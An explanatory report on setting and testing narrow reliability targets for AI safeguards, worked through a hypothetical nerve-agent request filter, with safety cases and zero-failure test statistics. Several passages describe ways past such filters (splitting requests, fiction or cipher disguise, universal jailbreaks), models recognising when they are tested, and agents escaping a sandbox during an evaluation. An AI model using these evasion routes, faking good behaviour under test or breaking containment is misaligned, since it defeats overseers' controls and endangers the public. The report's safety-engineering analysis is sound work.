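# Narrow reliability targets and the safety of complex systems

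## The question, and the difference between reliability, robustness and safety

A narrow reliability target sets a required success rate on one bounded task, defines failure, and states the conditions under which the rate must hold. Engineers have long set these targets for single parts of dangerous installations, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. Some AI researchers want to do the same for parts of AI systems, for instance by requiring a safeguard to stop 99.99% of one class of attack. The public needs the whole system not to hurt people, and researchers disagree about how much a highly reliable part contributes to that.

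### The exchange between Gooen and Byrnes

The disagreement came out in the comments under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a February 2026 blog post by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post uses AGI to mean AI that could do the work of a highly capable person without supervision. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam had wished for a specification hundreds of pages long that sets out how an AI should behave in each area of application and what error it is allowed to make there. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also examines what the engineering of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, could offer to AI developers' safety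 frameworks.

Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and comments as ozziegooen, thought that Byrnes had posed the problem at the wrong scale. Gooen wanted very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single pass of a large language model (one run on one input) against certain kinds of hacks. He was not planning to engineer the behaviour of huge populations of AI agents. He granted that his approach would leave the problems of large complex systems unsolved, just as vehicle engineering leaves many problems with vehicles unsolved, but thought it could still be a big part of the solution. He guessed that Byrnes might think a complex system gains nothing from robust parts, because everything of interest happens at the larger scale, and suspected that he himself would disagree.

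Byrnes replied that his objection was not about complexity. His example was a car engineered on a warm, dry indoor track, which can fail at high speed in cold rain even if it is the only car on the road. He argued that when conditions in use differ systematically from test conditions, engineers can rely on the test result only if they understand the system deeply enough to extrapolate.

So the guess was wrong, and the question behind it went unanswered. Byrnes was willing to believe that a language model can reach 99.99% on a specific task in a specific situation. In his last comment, Gooen supposed that they both favoured a lot of testing of small, low-level systems but disagreed about how much it would help with the broader problem. Two separate doubts about a narrow target remain. The rate may not hold outside the test, and even if it does, the surrounding system may not become any safer.

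A few months later, Gooen (2026) returned to his side of the argument in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, which proposed reserving expensive, highly reliable AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If safety measures make 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive, the whole system's cost rises by only about 10%. He conceded that the plan fails if risk is spread across so many tasks that nobody can isolate the dangerous ones. He does not expect this, but the case for narrow targets depends heavily on that expectation.

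### What high-reliability engineering requires

Byrnes does not claim to be an expert on these practices, but he saw them up close between 2015 and 2021 at a research and development firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the sun's corona. In his account, engineers start by knowing exactly what the thing should do in every situation that matters and which temperatures, loads and adversaries it will meet. They then need a model of how it works, from the tolerances of its components to the performance of the whole. The model includes the probability and consequences of component failures, which usually leads the engineers to build in redundancy and safety margins and to schedule inspections.

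Engineers use tests to check their model. When they put a sensor through a vibration test, they want it to pass, but they also want many measurements to compare with the predictions, because a mismatch reveals something the model left out. Even then, they don't rely on the design until full-scale trials under realistic conditions have also matched the predictions. There are exceptions, such as the sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which nobody could test inside the corona beforehand and which worked the first time. Byrnes's list also includes careful checks during construction and an organisation that analyses its faults and near misses.

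Byrnes's argument against carrying these practices over to an autonomous AGI starts with the first requirement. A sensor's job can be specified in one sentence, such as delivering a measurement every so many milliseconds with no more than a stated noise and drift. The job of an AGI that founds and runs a company can't be. In 1994 nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one yet, and an AGI in his position would be valuable because it could invent such things. Byrnes also considers specifying only what the AGI must not do. He answers that a clever system will find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions, while a system that reliably kept to their spirit would not need a long list. He still regards the engineering practices as the "bare minimum" for getting something right the first time in a new situation,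 but admits that he does not know how to apply them to such an AGI.

One commenter under the post explained why many people find this argument counterintuitive: much of the safety work on present chatbots consists of writing long specifications of how the model should behave, which grow as the models improve. And a narrow task escapes a good part of the difficulty in any case. A developer can say what a filter against one kind of attack should do, even if nobody can say what an artificial entrepreneur should do. The developer is in a weaker position on the environment, which includes people who are trying to get past the filter, and weaker again on the model of how the thing works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes machine-learning modules as black boxes *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026)

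 counts among the components whose reliability engineers may struggle to establish with confidence. For a filter of this kind, then, test results have to carry most of the weight that an engineering model would carry elsewhere.

### The terms, with one filter as the example

Suppose a company adds a filter that checks every message before its chatbot receives it and is meant to stop those that ask for instructions to make a nerve agent. Each such message is a demand, meaning one occasion on which a part must do its job. The filter fails on a demand when it lets the message through. The company requires it to stop 99.99% of demands that arrive as single messages in English.

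Reliability is the probability that a part does its specified job under stated conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from an American standard that defines it for software as the probability of running without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. For equipment that acts only when called on, such as the filter, engineers use the probability of failure on demand. The filter's target allows a probability of 0.0001. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar definition from an international standard, which also refers to given conditions. A notice on NIST's *Measure* page announces an update to the framework it belongs to, so the wording may change. Failure needs to be defined as carefully as the conditions. According to *Reliability Engineering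 for AI Systems* (2026), the definition must cover unacceptable processes, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions, as well as wrong outcomes, so a filter that stopped every attack but leaked its users' messages would count as failing.

The conditions include the mix of demands, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the filter stops 99.995% of plain requests but only 90% of those disguised as fiction. If one request in 10,000 is disguised this way, the filter fails about 0.6 times in 10,000 and meets its target. If one in ten is, the same filter fails about once in 100.

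Each nine of reliability cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. A part with two nines (99%) fails once in 100 demands, and a part with four nines (99.99%) once in 10,000. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts commercial aviation at about seven nines, with one flight in 16 million ending in a fatal accident. Crewed spaceflight has about two. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) gives NASA's limit as one chance in 270 of killing the crew on a mission, and puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches nearer 1%. A count of nines therefore means little without the number of demands and the harm a failure causes. A filter that exactly meets a four-nines target would still let through 100 of a million requests for nerve agent instructions. A commenter under Byrnes's post who had worked on large cloud systems reported that after about three nines, each further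 one costs far more money than the last and requires far greater sacrifices in features and development speed.

Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions depart from those stated or tested. If users start to write in cipher and the filter's block rate drops to 60%, the filter was reliable but is not robust. Byrnes accused Gooen of treating the two words as synonyms, with some justification, since Gooen moves from "robust" methods to "high reliability levels" within a sentence. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) instead attributes failures from fragility to an inadequate definition of the operating envelope, the inputs and conditions for which a reliability claim is made. On this view, the company should have listed cipher among the conditions from the start. This usefully makes whoever wrote the requirement responsible, but it helps only with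 conditions that someone can name in advance.

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from the whole system in use. It is a property of the chatbot, the filter, the users and the people around them together, not of the filter alone. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is that the chatbot has received a request for nerve agent instructions and can answer it. Harm may not follow, because the chatbot may refuse or the person asking may only want the instructions for a novel.

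### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

A user could instead split the request into a dozen ordinary chemistry questions. None of them asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, so the filter follows its specification and passes each one, and the chatbot's answers together give the user the recipe. The measured block rate is still 99.99%. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, named the "confusion of reliability and safety" among the limitations of two well-known schools of thought about accidents. That confusion makes cases like this one easy to miss. A reliable system can also be unsafe because its rare failures may be catastrophic, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note. For example, the one message in 10,000 that gets through may come from someone who has a laboratory.

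A system can also be safe when its filter is unreliable. If a filter misses one demand in five, but the small chatbot behind it cannot produce any chemistry at all, no nerve agent will result. Fail-safe design achieves this deliberately. If the filter crashes every hour but no message can reach the chatbot while the filter is down, the service will be unreliable, but users will be safe from this hazard. A filter that stops everything has a perfect block rate but makes the product useless. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns of a similar problem, systems that are safe only because they are "no longer meaningfully autonomous". A target for the block rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly stops.

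Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the words differently in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use reliability as the umbrella term for AI agents and place four things under it: consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, which they restrict to how often and how badly an agent breaks set constraints. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety because, they argue, an average would obscure an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

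Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, and it can hide the same thing. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (weight 1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks. Readers can distinguish the two agents only by looking at probability and severity separately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses the terms more as this report does, with safety meaning not causing harm and robustness meaning staying reliable when conditions are less than ideal. It treats robustness as often necessary for safety but never sufficient, because unsafe behaviour can emerge from an agent's tools, memory and control loops even when the underlying model is well aligned.

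### From the rate to the system

We need to answer several questions before we can judge from the filter's 99.99% target how safe people are from a nerve agent. The first is why the target should be 99.99% rather than 99% or 99.9999%. To set it, someone has to start from the harm that society will tolerate and work out how much of it the filter may cause. The company must then show that the filter meets the target, which takes a great many tests because failures are so rare. Whether any filter for an AI model has come near such a rate is a factual question. It is harder to say how much the rate protects against an attacker, who looks for a message that works and sends it again. Byrnes's doubt about conditions that the tests did not include also remains.

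Even if the rate holds up through all of this, the company still needs to know how well its safeguards work together, because a second safeguard behind the filter might catch what the filter misses or might miss the same messages for the same reason. It also needs some way to find the dozen chemistry questions, a danger that the filter's target does not cover. Gooen and Byrnes both argued from cars, where the question can be studied because manufacturers have fitted narrow safety features for decades and researchers can count the deaths.

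## How a target for one part is derived from a danger to the whole

The company's 99.99% target for its nerve agent filter still needs a justification. The method for finding one comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions that have to work when something dangerous happens, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.

### From the harm to the number

An engineer first names the harm, in this case people poisoned with a nerve agent that someone made with the chatbot's help, and then looks for hazards that could lead to it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for this called HAZOP, in which engineers go through a design's outputs and ask what might happen if each were late, wrong or absent. For AI, the paper suggests extra prompts, such as what might happen if an output "is a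 lie". An engineer using this method on the chatbot should find the hazard already named, a request that reaches the chatbot and that it can answer.

Eliminating the hazard altogether would be best. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, engineers first try to remove the fuel and anything that could ignite it. If they can't, they install a fire suppression system and then have to worry about it failing. The company could likewise train a chatbot that knows no chemistry, but it would lose the students and pharmacists among its customers. It installs a filter instead and has to decide how often the filter may fail.

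That depends on how much harm people will tolerate. Risk is usually the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a harm of a given severity, engineers can limit the risk by limiting the frequency. Suppose that a regulator tolerates 0.01 poisonings a year, or one in a century. Suppose also that there are 1,000 serious attempts a year to get the instructions, that the chatbot answers every request that gets past the filter, and that one success in ten leads to a poisoning. Without a filter there would be 100 poisonings a year (1,000 × 0.1). To bring 100 down to 0.01, the filter may let through only one attempt in 10,000:

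allowed pass rate = tolerated harms a year / (attempts a year × chance that a success leads to harm) = 0.01 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.0001

The required block rate is therefore 99.99%. The inputs are only illustrative, but the intermediate result of 100 poisonings can be used to check them. A company whose chatbot had run for a year with no filter and no poisonings would know that at least one input was far too high.

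In practice the filter might get only part of the allowance. If the regulator's 0.01 has to cover five equally dangerous routes to a chemical poisoning, each gets 0.002, and the filter may pass only one attempt in 50,000. If the chatbot also keeps answering while the filter is down, 53 minutes of downtime a year will let one attempt in 10,000 go unfiltered. That uses up the whole original allowance and leaves none for messages the filter misjudges. A fail-safe design, in which the chatbot stops whenever the filter does, avoids this loss.

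### Targets in aviation, industry and cars

Civil aviation sets its best-known target in a similar way. American guidance, as Bloomfield and Rushby report it, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and 1 billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. At the upper end that is 1.5 billion flight hours, so fewer than one failure in that time works out at roughly one per billion hours. The calculation is similar to the filter's, but its inputs are better because airlines know how many flights they make, while nobody knows how many would-be poisoners there are.

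Standards bodies also grade safety functions, so that engineers in different companies mean the same thing by a demanding requirement. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and functions at higher levels must fail less often. Bloomfield and Rushby associate the three lower levels with what they call weak to modest assurance, which can support failure rates of about one in a thousand to one in a million. The filter's one in 10,000 would fall within this range. They reserve "strong" for aviation's one in a billion, and suggest that an AGI that threatened human existence might need one in a trillion. They call these allocations speculative, because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use, what people do with them and what harm they can cause.

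Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. To assign a level, engineers judge how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how well the driver could avoid an accident. Two faults with equally severe consequences can therefore have different levels if drivers can easily recover from only one of them.

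The tolerable level of harm has to be set separately, and for self-driving cars it is far from obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby put American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, with slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. One death per billion miles would be a tenfold improvement, but Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that was nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he said that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. The target might therefore have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which would make it at least as strict as aviation's. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. The taxi's operator, Cruise, lost its licence for the city, although its poor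 initial response probably contributed. A regulator who sets a tolerable frequency has to take into account that people evidently do not weigh all deaths equally.

### How far the target depends on guesses

An error in any input directly causes an error in the filter's target. The table changes the inputs by a factor of ten, which is not a large error for quantities nobody has measured.

| Change | Attempts a year | Successes that lead to harm | Tolerated harms a year | Allowed pass rate | Required block rate |
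|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| More attempts | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
| Harm less likely | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| More harm tolerated | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| All three inputs less favourable | 10,000 | 1 in 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.99999% |
| All three inputs more favourable | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 90% |

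The allowed pass rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of a million. One row requires a filter that is 99.99999% reliable, while a mediocre filter is enough for the other.

Better data would narrow this range somewhat. The company can count the requests its filter stops, but it does not see the ones that get through, and it has to guess which requesters are serious. The chance that a success leads to harm is even harder to estimate, because nerve agent attacks are so rare that there is little data on them. The tolerated frequency is a political choice that data cannot settle, though a regulator could set an exact value.

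If the company assumed the worst throughout, it would need a filter that lets through only one attempt in ten million. To get close to that, it would probably have to block many harmless chemistry questions. It would also have little hope of proving that the filter met the target, because the number of tests required rises with each extra nine of reliability.

I think it's more useful to treat the target as provisional and keep the inputs next to it.

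If a new version of the chatbot gives clearer instructions, so that one success in two leads to harm instead of one in ten, the allowed pass rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, even though the filter is the same. A company that remembered only the 99.99% target, and not how it was derived, would not know that the target had to rise.

### What makes a task well specified

The calculation is worth doing only if testers can tell when the filter has failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* requires a reliability claim to combine a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system relies on, and the drift and attacks its developers expect. The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it is valid only while the conditions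 stay materially the same. If the company retrains its filter or lets users upload photographs, it has to repeat the tests that the change affects.

The paper gives an example of such a claim for self-driving cars tested in California. The function is driving on public roads, and the envelope is the state's roads between December 2017 and November 2019, with cars from four companies. A failure is a disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode. The companies reported 479 disengagements and the miles driven, from which the paper calculates rates of 0.083 per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero after allowing for the irregular scatter of the monthly counts. In that case, the paper advises continuing to monitor and not reporting progress.

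Disengagements are well specified, but they don't measure safety. If a car drives dangerously and nobody takes over, no disengagement is recorded, and the researchers warn against pooling disengagements with collisions. Any narrow target carries the same risk, because a failure that testers can easily count may be only loosely related to the harm.

A strict target also requires a precise definition of failure. Suppose two chemists label 10,000 test messages and disagree about whether 50 of them ask for nerve agent instructions. The filter's target allows only one failure in 10,000, so its measured result will depend more on which chemist the company believes than on the filter. With a 99% target, the disagreement would matter much less. Before the company can claim 99.99%, it has to settle such borderline cases in writing or exclude them from the claim and deal with them separately.

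An instruction to do no harm, by contrast, can't be given a meaningful target of 99.99%. If a chemistry teacher asks the chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, the answer could help a class or a poisoner. Whether it did harm depends on what somebody does months later, so no tester can score the answer when it is given. The envelope would also have to include every subject that users might raise. Such an instruction may still be useful in training a model, but to set targets, engineers first have to break it down into hazards and write a requirement for each, as they did for the filter. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that hazard analysis "is not an exact science", so some harms may end up with no requirement.

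### The argument back up to the whole

Once the filter has a target and some test results, the company still has to use them to argue that the public is safe. In other industries it would write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also requires a body of evidence, and limits the conclusion to "a given application in a given environment".

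The argument is structured as a tree. Its top claim is that the chatbot causes no more than 0.01 poisonings a year. This claim depends on four others: there are no more than 1,000 attempts, the filter passes no more than one attempt in 10,000, no more than one success in ten leads to harm, and nobody can get the instructions from the chatbot by a route that avoids the filter. Each of these needs support from evidence or further claims. The measured block rate supports only the claim about the filter, and if any of the others is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

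*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a full tree for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer measures how much time each member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered, so the result is an amount of effort rather than the share of requests blocked.

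This effort goes into a more elaborate version of the filter's sum:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, so the integral averages the chance of success over people who give up early and people who persist. The safeguards reduce risk by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant could make 300 requests in 30 days and then have a 20% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice reaches a 20% chance only after 90 days, by which time many people will have given up.

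The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. This corrects a weakness in the filter calculation, which attributes every poisoning to the chatbot, even those by people who would have found the instructions elsewhere. But a developer who has only a block rate can't use this model until someone has converted that rate into hours of an attacker's time.

Much of the tree depends on judgement. The red team's hours are measured, and a separate test measures how hard it is to get round account bans. But experts decide whether the harmful requests are representative and whether the assistant could cause serious harm in any other way. They also estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time people will spend, and they adjust for illegal methods that the red team can't try. The claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is based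 on the company's own policies.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They write that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose them conservatively. The model is useful because it lets the developer examine what would happen if things went wrong. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears, which is a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in the field. The risk exceeds the threshold three months later, so a developer who reacts within one month is in time. That result depends on novices needing a long time to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of dangers that need only a few requests.

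One of their supporting arguments may also become outdated. They argue that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. By September 2026 OpenAI was advising developers to track whether their models recognise that they are being tested.

That advice comes from the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian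 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover deploying models inside or outside the company.

They too mix rates with judgement. OpenAI recommends a live monitor with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of the model's misaligned actions. Developers can measure recall in much the same way as a block rate. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other items that no test can settle, such as written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a complete account of the remaining risks. He thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His doubt seems fair, because measuring the listed risks cannot show that the list is complete.

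### Putting the assurance around the AI part

Bloomfield and Rushby would rest less of the argument on the AI part. Like Byrnes, they hold that tests should support an understanding of the design, and nobody has that understanding of a machine-learning model. Under what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the model itself good enough through training, testing and internal guardrails, and then rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective, under which developers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that monitor it and intervene when it goes wrong. Some of these systems may use AI, but the last ones should be conventional components that engineers can fully understand. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way.

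Bloomfield and Rushby divide the possible states of a system into normal operation, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. For a train, stopping after detecting a fault is a safe failure and crashing is an unsafe one. For the chatbot, a missed request is an error. If the chatbot then refuses to answer, the system has recovered. If it answers but the police find the person before any nerve agent exists, the failure is still safe. They accept that learning from failures can be reasonable for some new technologies, but not where the harm is irreversible, so here the company has to intervene before the poisoning.

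They would work on the other inputs to the filter's calculation as well as the pass rate. Suppose that chemical suppliers start to check the licences of everyone who orders certain ingredients, and that this cuts the share of successes that lead to harm from one in ten to one in 100. The number of poisonings would then stay the same if the filter passed one attempt in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, so the company would need one nine fewer. An inspector can also check a licensing rule far more easily than the inside of a neural network. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures outside their safety case but note that their model could include them.

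Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a gap in this approach. A guard has to recognise the danger, and sometimes only AI can do that. For example, a system that stops a self-driving car from hitting other cars must first detect them. The nerve agent filter that guards the chatbot is also a machine-learning model, so on their view the company should not take its good behaviour for granted. They propose using guards that work in different ways, and narrowing the operating conditions for each perception task, to reduce how much any one model has to be trusted.

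Conventional guards can fail as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, although they were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out, and monitors most of their use. It also lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced.

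OpenAI depends most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once the model is in use, it needs access to people's files and tools, so the company has to rely more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the product. Developers can therefore follow Bloomfield and Rushby most closely before the model is of much use to anyone. As they give it more access, the safety case depends more on the reliability of the system's AI parts.

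## How many tests it takes to show a very low failure rate

Suppose the company sends its filter 10,000 different requests for nerve agent instructions and the filter stops every one. The company needs more tests than this to confirm the 99.99% target, because a filter that lets through one request in 5,000, twice what the target allows, has a 14% chance of stopping all 10,000. A short formula gives the number of tests needed.

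### The zero-failure bound

Call the filter's true failure rate p. The filter then stops any one test message with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances for the next, it stops n messages in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The company wants a filter that misses the target to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

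n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. For p = 0.0001, the exact formula gives 29,956 tests without a failure. Statisticians would then say that the filter meets its target with 95% confidence. This means that a filter at or over the limit would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that this filter has a 95% probability of being good enough.

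| Required success rate | Failures the target allows | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million |

Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of tests by ten. The last column comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure, n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), to the probability of no failures and again setting the total to 5%.

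A company might prefer the longer test because good filters often fail the zero-failure test. A filter that only just meets the target will nearly always fail it. Even one ten times better than required, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, has only a 74% chance of handling 29,956 messages without a miss. If the company runs 47,400 tests and allows one failure, that filter's chance of passing rises to 92%. But the company has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for 29,956 messages and extends the test only after seeing a failure, a filter exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

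The company may instead retrain the filter on the message that got through. It then has a new filter and must restart the count, with messages that it has not used in training. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that earlier tests do not carry over because an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair other than running the software for a long time without a failure.

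Fixing faults also improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. After testers of a command and control system had found and fixed 40 faults, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. By the 130th failure it had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the testers were left with faults that rarely caused one.

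### One failure in a billion hours

By the same arithmetic, testing is infeasible for the strictest reliability targets in engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

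Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with evidence. If an observer with no prior knowledge of the software has watched it run for a time T without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is T / (T + t). This probability is one half when t equals T, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure has to watch a billion such hours first.

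*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a developer would need at least 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate an equally low death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years. Crashes and injuries happen often enough for a few million miles to be informative, but the report concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths.

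Butler and Finelli's most encouraging calculation for narrow tasks shows that testing time depends on how many demands a system has to handle and how quickly testers can present them. In their example, each test takes a tenth of a second and the system must again have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Testing takes 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one a month, because a system used so rarely can fail much more often per input and still meet the target. They took little comfort from this, since a flight control computer receives about ten inputs a second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

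The nerve agent filter, however, is close to their favourable case. It may face 1,000 serious attempts a year, while testers can send it ten messages a second and finish 29,956 tests in 50 minutes. The company could repeat the tests with fresh messages for every new version. Each copy of an AI agent meant to run a business for a year produces one test result a year, and testers may not agree on whether it succeeded. Car engineers already benefit from this difference. Kalra and Paddock point out that manufacturers can test a curtain airbag in a laboratory because it is much simpler than a self-driving car and engineers can define and recreate its operating conditions. Ease of testing is probably the best practical argument for Gooen's preference for narrow tasks.

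### What evidence from before the tests can add

The way a reactor's protection system or a filter was built is evidence of how reliable it is, so several researchers have tried to combine test results with this kind of earlier evidence. But the earlier evidence has to be strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, assessors want even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, although they are willing to test it for only 1,000. To justify those odds after so short a test, they must already almost believe in them before testing starts.

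A good record with similar products adds only limited confidence in a new one. If a company has built ten filters with the same method, all ten met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1) / (n + 2) gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. This calculation assumes that the new filter is similar to the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

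Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have developed since 2011, requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative method uses whichever prior fits the partial statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the basic version for tests without a failure.

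For the filter, the least favourable belief puts the 80% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 20% just above the limit of one in 10,000. Let θ be the prior confidence (0.8), e the better failure rate (0.00001) and b the limit (0.0001). After n tests without a failure,

confidence that the filter meets its target = θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

This reaches 95% after about 17,300 tests, far fewer than 29,956. With a prior confidence of 90%, about 8,300 tests are enough. With a prior confidence of 50%, the company needs about 32,700, so it saves no tests, but it gets a direct probability that the filter is good enough, which the zero-failure bound does not provide.

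*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) used this approach to revisit Kalra and Paddock's question. One of the researchers defended the change in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list of safety engineers. He considered it more realistic to ask how far driving increases the confidence developers already have, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions. But he complained that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako derived worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in future, which may be closer to what an operator wants to know.

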